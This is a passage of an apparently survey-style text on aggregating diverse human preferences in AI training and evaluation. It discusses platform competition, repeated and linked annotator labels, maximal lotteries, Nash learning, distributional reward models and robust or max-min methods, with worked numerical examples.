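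Adding a third platform solves the problem. If all three offered A, each would earn 0.17, so one of them could do better by switching to B and earning 0.18. This assumes that platforms value how well they serve their users, not just how many they have. If they counted only users, offering B would bring in 20% of the population, and there would have to be six platforms before that was clearly better than an equal share of the users of A.

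A new model can also reduce variety. Wei and colleagues give an example with two platforms and two equal-sized groups of users. The table shows the scores of their two original models and one possible set of scores for a new model that has the effect they describe.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the first half of users | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Score for the second half | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
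| Average | 0.625 | 0.825 | 0.84 |

At first, one platform offers model 1 and the other offers model 2. Each half of the users gets its better option, and average utility is 0.85. When a new model with the highest average score becomes available, both platforms adopt it. Neither would gain by switching back, because a platform earns 0.42 when the two share all users with the new model, but would earn only 0.40 by serving the second half with model 2. Average utility falls to 0.84, because the first half gains 0.01 and the second half loses 0.03.

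The loss is small, and the example proves only that such a loss is possible. Wei and colleagues also ran simulations with five image-generating models and six groups of users with different tastes, using a program instead of human judges. With three platforms, adding distinctive models to the pool increased variety, but adding a close substitute for the leading model made the platforms converge. With all five models available, going from one platform to six increased both variety and average utility, though utility never reached the best possible level. They prove that a new platform does no harm if its best choice of model gives no existing platform a reason to change its own. Without that condition, a new platform can lower average utility.

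In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about a different kind of market, in which companies have their own agendas. For example, a drug manufacturer might want its medical chatbot to recommend the company's products. Each company first commits to how its chatbot will behave, and each user then picks the chatbot that helps her most.

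Collina and colleagues assume that each company's interests can be split into one part for each user, and that some combination of the companies' parts for a given user, with no negative weights, comes close to that user's own interests. No single company has to share her interests, but the companies' biases have to differ enough to balance out. If companies can also personalise their chatbots, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a chatbot devoted to her interests that knew only what all the companies know.

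If each company must offer the same chatbot to everyone, the chatbots can end up telling users almost nothing useful. Collina and colleagues construct a case where this happens because a company may withhold information from everyone to stop some users from acting on it. They also tested their assumption on public opinion data, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. The assumption held approximately, and more closely with more models, but some groups were harder to match than others.

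The two papers' findings conflict less than they seem to. In Wei and colleagues' market, each platform offers everyone the same model, so it has to give up the majority to attract the minority. If one of the two platforms in the 80/20 example could offer both A and B, it would keep half the majority, attract the whole minority, and earn 0.42 instead of 0.25. It would add the second model if doing so cost less than the extra 0.17. Competition is therefore more likely to help minorities when a company can cheaply treat users differently. It may not help a group that is too small to pay for its own model, such as the speakers of a language with little training data.

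### What a longer list costs

All of these methods assume that people can find the option on the list that suits them best. Cai and Zheng have the user pick her favourite answer, and suggest that a small auxiliary model could do this for her in practice. Such a model would have to predict individual tastes, which offering several answers was meant to avoid. A user who chooses for herself has to read all the answers, and the company has to pay to generate them.

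The benefit of each extra answer also shrinks quickly. Going from k answers to k + 1 raises the guaranteed win rate by 1/((k+1)(k+2)). The second answer adds 17 percentage points, the third adds 8, and the tenth adds about 1, but each takes about as long to read. Two or three answers therefore seem a sensible limit for most prompts, and even a second is probably a waste when a request has one correct answer.

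Choosing between models takes longer than choosing between answers, since a person may need days of use to learn which model suits her. Many people will take the first model on the list. In the first population, a locally stable ranking could start A, B, F, but this would not help someone from the minority who tries only A.

Such a ranking could also mislead people who read it as an order of quality. F would be in third place even though its Borda score, 0.40, is the lowest of the six. A developer looking for a replacement for A might wrongly conclude that F is better than C for the average user. A site could avoid this confusion by publishing the stable list next to the ordinary ranking and explaining what each one is for.

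Local stability does not protect groups that don't exceed the threshold. The 20% minority in the 80/20 example has no claim on a list of five, because its share is not more than 1/5, but it would have one on a list of six. A group that makes up 1% of users would need a list of more than 100 models. A group's members must also agree on one missing model. If 40% of people dislike everything on a list of three, but half of them want one missing model and half want another, neither half is large enough to have a claim.

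Local stability entitles even a group of 40% to only one model it likes. On a list of ten, a proportional share would be four. Haghtalab and colleagues consider stricter standards that give larger groups more places. For one of these standards, they prove that a site cannot reliably check whether a list of k models meets it if the site only asks people to rank k models at a time.

The test also ignores how strongly people feel. A group of 40% that would slightly prefer a missing model has a claim to a place on a list of three models, while a group of 5% for whom no listed model works at all does not. Under a rule based on average utility, the smaller group could win a place if its need were great enough, but a developer would first have to measure that need.

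## Asking more of each annotator, and using other voting rules

A company that collects one anonymous label from each annotator can't tell how much the choice of model matters to any of them. It can ask each annotator for more information, or combine the same labels by a different rule. A different rule can limit the harm from not knowing about strong feelings, but it can't recover them from the labels.

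### What a second answer from the same person adds

A can win 80% of its comparisons because four in five people always prefer it or because everyone picks it four times out of five. In both cases, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. But if the developer asks one annotator the same question twice, her answers always match in the first case and differ 32% of the time in the second.

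Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this comparison into a measure of lasting disagreement. Count a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as −1, and average each person's votes over many repeats. Let τ be the variance of these personal averages across the population. Then

disagreement between strangers − disagreement within one person = τ/2.

If four in five people always prefer A, τ is 0.64. If everyone is equally noisy, τ is 0.

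Repeating a comparison doesn't identify annotators who have no preference and answer only because they must. To identify them, the developer has to let annotators abstain. The table shows three populations that each split 50–50 in a forced choice.

| Population | Two strangers disagree | One person disagrees with herself | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses noisily between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
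| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking each annotator the same question more than once distinguishes the divided population from the noisy one and the one without preferences. Letting annotators abstain identifies the population without preferences. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both repeats and abstentions to measure lasting disagreement and missing preferences together. These distinctions matter because a developer can average out noise, but might offer a divided population two models and should probably ask people without a preference a better question.

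The measures are still coarse. An abstention may mean a tie, a refusal or an inner conflict, and people may disagree consistently because they read the question differently. The method also needs many labels if a developer wants an answer for every pair of responses. In the setting that Saravanan and colleagues simulated, their guarantee requires about 9,000 repeated pairs of labels for a single question at 95% confidence, although the method usually reached the right decision in their simulations with at most 64. A developer would more realistically repeat a small sample of questions to learn how noisy the labels are in general.

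### How many repeats a ranking needs

Two answers per person are enough to measure lasting disagreement but may not show which model is better on average. At a β of about 4.9, single labels can't distinguish the 80/20 example from a version with the models' names swapped, because A wins half of its comparisons in both. The table shows how many people would pick A every time.

| Answers per person | Original version (B is better) | Names swapped (A is better) |
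|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 19% | 23% |

A third answer from each annotator distinguishes the two versions. In the original, A's supporters barely prefer it, so they often pick B within three answers. With the names swapped, A's supporters are a fifth of the population and hardly ever pick B, so more people pick A all three times. That share is 23%, compared with 19% in the original, and a developer would need roughly 700 people, answering three times each, to detect the difference reliably.

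Three answers per person are not always enough to rank two models by average utility. Aiyer and Shao point out that if p is one person's probability of choosing A, d answers per person reveal only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to the dth power. They construct pairs of populations that have the same averages but opposite rankings by average utility. They prove that ruling out such pairs requires the number of answers per person to grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the difference between the models' average utilities, and that this rate is sufficient. Halving Δ therefore adds a fixed number of answers per person.

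The obvious method is to estimate each person's utility gap from how often she picks A, cap the estimate at 1 because utilities run from 0 to 1, and average over people. This needs many more repeats. If someone's true gap is 1, chance can push her estimate down but the cap stops it from going up, so the average is too low. This bias shrinks slowly, and the number of repeats has to grow as 1/Δ², so halving Δ quadruples it.

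Aiyer and Shao avoid the problem with a formula for the utility gap that has no cap. Writing q for 1 − p, the gap is

(1/β) × [(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …].

p³ is the chance that the person picks A three times in a row, and q³ is the same chance for B. The developer can therefore award 1 point for the first answer, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, counting points for A as positive and points for B as negative. The scoring stops when the person switches, and the switched answer earns nothing. Someone who answers A, A, A, B scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, which the developer divides by β. Averaged over enough people, these scores approach the difference in average utility.

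Most people don't need to answer many times. In a randomised version, the developer draws a usually small number of repeats for each person in advance, and gives later answers more weight because fewer people give them. If only a quarter of people are asked for an answer, it counts four times as much. The average number of answers per person stays constant as Δ shrinks. In a simulation where Δ fell from 0.06 to 0.002, the average ranged from 1 to 2.24, although a few people had to answer more often.

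Repeats don't reduce the number of people a developer has to recruit, which still grows roughly as 1/Δ². The results also treat β as fixed, but the number of repeats needed depends heavily on it. Under the bound Aiyer and Shao prove, keeping this estimator's bias below 0.01 takes about 12 repeats at β = 1 and about 400 at β = 5. At β = 5, someone with a utility gap of 1 picks the worse model only once in 150 comparisons, so a few repeats can't distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one. Other estimators may need fewer repeats, but none can measure intensity if people choose without noise.

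### What repeats assume about people

The mathematics assumes that each repeat is independent of the last, as if the annotator had forgotten her earlier answer. A real person may remember it and repeat it to be consistent. If everyone does this, each person's score has the same size and depends only on her first answer, so the ranking is the same as with single votes. In the 80/20 example at β = 10, independent repeats would correctly favour B, but with perfect memory A would win again, with 58% of first answers. Memory also makes a noisy population look divided, because people contradict themselves less often.

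Waiting a few weeks between repeats would probably help, though this is hard to arrange with anonymous visitors. A developer could also ask the two models for fresh answers to the same prompt, but the person would be judging different text. Both papers test their methods only on simulated annotators, who have no memory. Gölz and colleagues are more cautious in their analysis, which allows one person's repeated answers to be perfectly correlated.

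Existing datasets contain few repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that an Arena dataset from January 2024 has 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three votes per person, mostly about different prompts and models.

Repeats measure the utility gap multiplied by β, which Aiyer and Shao assume is known and the same for everyone. If β varies between annotators, the average gives too much weight to careful annotators and too little to hasty ones.

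### Linking different answers to one person

A developer can learn something from knowing that two labels came from the same person, even if they concern different questions. Shirali and colleagues use such links to improve the usual estimate of average utility. Standard training treats the average win probability as if it were the logistic function of the average gap. Let g be the average utility gap multiplied by β, and V the variance of those multiplied gaps across people. A better approximation is

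win probability ≈ σ(g) + ½ × σ″(g) × V,

where σ″ measures how sharply the logistic curve bends at g. In the 80/20 example at β = 5, g is −0.4 and V is 3.24. Ignoring the variance predicts a win probability of 40% for A, and the correction raises this to 48%. The true figure is 50%, so the correction removes about three quarters of the error.

No standard estimator can recover V from labels that aren't linked by annotator. If the labels are linked, the developer can train a second model to predict how one person will answer two different questions, then use it to predict her answers to the same question asked twice. No annotator has to answer a question twice, so remembering the first answer can't affect the second. But the model has to generalize from different questions to identical ones, and the correction is still only an approximation.

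If the developer knows which types of user exist and can collect a label from each type on every question, it can learn average utility exactly, at least in principle. Suppose that a panel of five people represents the population in the 80/20 example, four from the majority and one from the minority. If we look only at cases where all five agree, the odds that they agree on A instead of B are

e^(β × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.8)) = e^(−0.4β).

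These odds correctly favour B for any positive β, because multiplying the five people's odds adds their utility gaps. However, the panel agrees only 6% of the time at β = 1 and 0.5% at β = 10, and all the other labels go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, any method of this kind that trains the language model directly has to discard every disagreement.

In their simulation with three types of user, this approach raised the share of test pairs that the trained language model ordered correctly from 67.4% to 71.7%, about the same gain as for reward models. But they repeatedly sampled the three simulated users until all three agreed, and real annotators would have to be paid for every attempt. Shirali and colleagues suggest a more practical alternative: training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the models' scores. This uses all the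 labels, but the developer has to know each annotator's type and pay to train and store several models.

### Asking how much better

A strength-of-preference scale takes annotators much less effort, because it adds only one click. If the options are "slightly better" and "much better", the majority in the noiseless 80/20 example would say that A is slightly better and the minority that B is much better. If "much" counts three times as much as "slightly", A wins by 0.8 × 1 to 0.2 × 3, or 0.8 to 0.6. If it counts five times as much, B wins by 1.0 to 0.8. The minority's utility gap is eight times as large, but the developer can't learn this from the clicks and has to choose the weight.

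People also use words differently, so one annotator may call every difference large while another never does. Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence on ratings from 0 to 100 suggests that some people aren't even consistent with themselves. A scale also gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. With a weight of five, A would win again if just over one in sixteen members of the majority said "much better" when they meant "slightly better".

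It still seems wasteful to collect preference strengths and then discard them, as Lambert says most developers do. The scale at least separates people who care from people who barely do, as a tie button does. A developer could also check what the ratings mean by repeating some questions. If people who say "much better" change their minds as often as people who say "slightly better", the strength rating isn't measuring much.

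### The maximal lottery

Developers who can't collect new data can still count the old labels differently, for example by using a maximal lottery. This rule chooses a model at random, with probabilities that no alternative can beat on average. The probabilities come from a game in which two players each name a model without seeing the other's choice. If the first player's model beats the second's by 60 to 40, the first player gains 20 points and the second loses 20. The maximal lottery is a random strategy that at least breaks even on average, whatever the other player does. Such a strategy exists because the game is zero-sum (one player's gain is always the other's loss) and treats both players alike.

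It matters most when majorities form a cycle. Suppose that A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 65 to 35, and C beats A by 75 to 25. The margins are 20, 30 and 50 points. Write a, b and c for the probabilities of the three models. The lottery breaks even against each model if

- against A: 50c = 20b
- against B: 20a = 30c
- against C: 30b = 50a.

The solution is a = 0.3, b = 0.5 and c = 0.2. When three models form a cycle, each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

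| | Probability in the lottery | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.425 |
| B | 50% | 0.525 |
| C | 20% | 0.550 |

The Borda count picks C because C beats A so heavily, but C gets the lowest probability in the lottery. In the game, a player who often named C would lose to an opponent who named B, and B loses only to A, by a fairly narrow margin.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons to prefer maximal lotteries to a Bradley–Terry ranking. The method doesn't assume that people share one scale of quality, and adding copies of a model doesn't affect the other models' chances of being chosen. A company therefore can't help its main model by entering weaker versions of it, as it can under a Borda count.

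A maximal lottery resolves cycles, which a majority vote can't do. But if one model beats every other, even by 51 to 49, the lottery picks it every time. In the noiseless 80/20 example it always picks A, so the minority gets no share of the outcome.

It does have a better worst case than a Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is (1/2 + o(1))β, meaning that it approaches β/2 as β grows, which matches the lowest distortion any rule can guarantee. The proof needs only one step. The lottery L wins at least half of its comparisons with the best model b, so the inequality behind the Borda limit gives

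U(L) − U(b)/k ≥ 0, or U(b) ≤ k × U(L).

The Borda proof uses the inequality twice, which is why its limit is k² instead of k. Both limits are worst cases, so they don't show which rule does better on ordinary data. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether a maximal lottery would identify the most useful models on Arena more accurately.

Collecting several labels from each person doesn't improve this worst case, because the lottery uses only the win rates of each pair and ignores which labels came from the same person. A developer who pays for the extra labels has to use a method that keeps track of who gave each label.

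### Training a model with the same game

Nash learning from human feedback applies the maximal lottery to a model's answers. It estimates the probability that one answer beats another, whereas ordinary RLHF gives each answer one score. It then trains the language model to win at least half the time against any competing model. Both the model and its competitor have to stay close to the reference model, so neither can win with answers that the trained model could never produce.

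Nash learning avoids the failure described earlier, in which RLHF chose answer b although answer a had more than six times its average utility. It compares a and b directly and chooses a, which wins 71% of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning keeps the same distortion limit of k no matter how close the model has to stay to its reference or how often each pair appears in the data.

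The guarantee assumes unlimited data, though. In that example, a third answer, c, appears 200 times as often as a or b, so if the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently, only about one comparison in 400 puts a against b. Detecting a 71% win rate takes about 44 direct comparisons, or around 18,000 labels in total. A preference model can predict the result from similar pairs, but a wrong prediction gives the game the wrong payoffs.

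### Giving each answer its proportional share

Population-proportional alignment, a method from 2025, tries to give each answer a probability close to the share of people whose favourite it is. Pairwise labels give only an upper limit on that share. Everyone whose favourite is A prefers A to every other answer, so A's share can be no larger than its lowest win probability against any of them. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to this limit.

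With two options, the result is exactly proportional if people choose without noise, so A gets 80% and B gets 20% in the 80/20 example. The average utility is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.516, slightly better than always choosing A but worse than always choosing B.

With more options, the shares can be far from proportional. In both six-model populations from the previous section, A's lowest win probability is 0.6 and every other model's is 0.4. The six values add up to 2.6, so A gets 0.6/2.6 = 23% and the others get 15% each. In the first population, F is the favourite of 40% of people but gets only 15%, while B, C, D and E together get 62% although nobody ranks any of them first. In the second population, F is nobody's favourite but also gets 15%.

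The method does guarantee every group of supporters some probability of getting its favourite. An option's probability is always at least its true share of favourites divided by the sum of the limits, which is 38% of a proportional share here. A maximal lottery would give F zero probability. But people often get an answer they like less, including answers that a majority rejects. That may be acceptable for restaurant suggestions but not for medical advice, where giving a popular mistake its proportional share would harm people.

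### Estimating a spread for each answer

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains one model to give each answer a range of possible utilities instead of a single number. The range might be a bell curve with its own mean and width. The model learns these curves from the same binary labels, fitting them so that the chance of a random draw from one answer's curve exceeding a draw from the other's matches the observed votes.

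A wide curve means that the answer may be good in one context and bad in another. To measure this over a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use r², the share of the variation in estimated utility that comes from differences between the answers' means. If the means have a variance of 4 and the curves have an average variance of 1, r² is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A value near 1 means that little of the variation comes from the width of the curves.

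When trained on the Anthropic dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the method detected that hidden context was affecting the votes, even though it had no information about which instruction each annotator had followed.

The method can't identify the hidden context. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous votes on a single pair aren't enough to distinguish noise from lasting disagreement. A distributional model separates them only through its assumptions about the shape of the curves and how they vary between answers. A low r² is best read as a reason to investigate, perhaps by repeating some questions or recording more about the annotators.

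A developer can also use the curves to make a chatbot more cautious, by ranking answers by a low percentile of their estimated utility instead of the mean. This penalises an answer that is very helpful under one instruction and very harmful under the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues report that it greatly reduced how often the scorer ranked harmful answers to jailbreak prompts above harmless ones. But where harm isn't the issue, a cautious rule can choose a model with lower average utility. In their example with models D, E and F, the utilities at the fifth percentile are 0, 1 and 2, so the rule would choose F, although its average utility is only a third of D's.

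### Robust lotteries on Arena and HUMAINE

If the developer knows which group each vote came from, it can choose models that do reasonably well in every group. Khalaf and colleagues propose this partly because a maximal lottery can change abruptly when the mix of voters changes. In their example, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80 to 20. Spanish speakers agree, except that they prefer model 3 to model 1 by 80 to 20. The lottery always chooses model 1 if 51% of voters are English speakers, but chooses models 1 and 3 about half the time each if 49% are.

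A robust lottery instead has the highest guaranteed win rate over a range of possible mixes of groups, with the range set by a number ρ. At ρ = 0, the developer trusts the mix in the data, and the result is an ordinary maximal lottery. At ρ = 1, the lottery guards against any mix, including one made up entirely of the group that likes it least.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 37,109 Arena votes from 2025 covering 23 models. They grouped the votes by prompt language: 26,172 in English, 4,842 in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese. The ordinary maximal lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. A robust lottery spread its choice over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On held-out votes, raising ρ increased the win rate in the worst-off group and modestly lowered it in the best-off groups.

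The robust version was also less sensitive to chance. The ordinary lottery's win rate was about 6 percentage points higher on the votes used to choose it than on new votes. For the robust version with ρ = 1, the difference was about 2 points.

The evidence that language groups really disagree is weaker than the reported rates suggest. Khalaf and colleagues report "reversal rates" of 42 to 47% for the five pairs of models with the most disagreement. A reversal means that two groups drawn at random favour opposite models. The highest rate, 47%, is for Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude Opus 4, where the 54 English votes leaned one way and the 32 votes in other languages leaned the other. That rate is 2 × (54/86) × (32/86), so it reflects how many votes came from each side, not how strongly the sides disagreed. The Chinese group had cast five votes. Among 253 pairs, a few such splits would occur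 by chance.

On HUMAINE, the researchers grouped votes on 15 models by ethnicity, with between 1,392 and 14,266 votes per group, and separately by politics. The lowest win rates again rose with ρ. A robust lottery protects only groups defined in advance, and the researchers did not test grouping by age, although Petrova and colleagues had found that rankings differed more by age than by ethnicity or politics.

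The choice of ρ is mostly a value judgment. Khalaf and colleagues give a formula for the ρ needed to allow for chance in the measured group sizes, and for the Arena data it gives about 0.02. A developer who sets ρ to 1 is therefore deciding that the worst-off group should come first, whatever its size. In the noiseless 80/20 example, with the majority and minority as the two groups, the robust lottery at ρ = 1 chooses A or B with equal probability. This raises average utility to 0.54, from 0.50 with A alone. In the other population from the opening section, where the majority strongly prefers A and the minority hardly cares, the lottery is the same, but it lowers average utility to 0.51, from 0.82 with A alone.

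### Training for the worst-off group

Max-min training applies a similar principle to utilities instead of win rates. The developer trains one reward model per group, then trains the language model to raise the average score of whichever group currently has the lowest. Gölz and colleagues cite a 2024 argument by Chakraborty and colleagues for such methods: ordinary RLHF may follow the majority group and ignore the minority. The robust lotteries offer some evidence that protecting the worst-off group can work on votes from real people, but they choose between finished models and don't train one.

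If only one model can be released, max-min chooses B in the 80/20 example, because the worse-off group gets 0.5 from B and 0.1 from A. In the other population it chooses A, because the worse-off group gets 0.5 from A and 0.1 from B. In both cases, the chosen model also has the higher average utility.

The drawback of max-min appears when the system can mix answers. In the other population, the best mixture for the worse-off group uses A's answers 56% of the time and B's the rest, which gives both groups a utility of 0.54. Compared with always using A, the minority gains 0.04 and the majority loses 0.36. In the 80/20 example, max-min also mixes answers, but this lowers the minority's utility. Always using B would give the minority 0.9 and the majority 0.5, so the majority is the worse-off group. The mixture gives both groups 0.54 and lowers the average from 0.58 to 0.54.

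Max-min also depends on where each group's utility scale starts, which we can't learn from comparisons, so Shirali and colleagues' proof in favour of weighted sums rules it out. Comparing win rates instead, as robust lotteries do, avoids this problem but gives a group that cares a little as much weight as one that cares a lot.

The developer also has to know which group each annotator belongs to. It can record this, or infer it by finding people who vote alike, which requires several linked labels from each person. Very small groups are harder to handle because a reward model trained on a few dozen labels may give a low score by mistake, and max-min would then adjust the whole system to raise that score.
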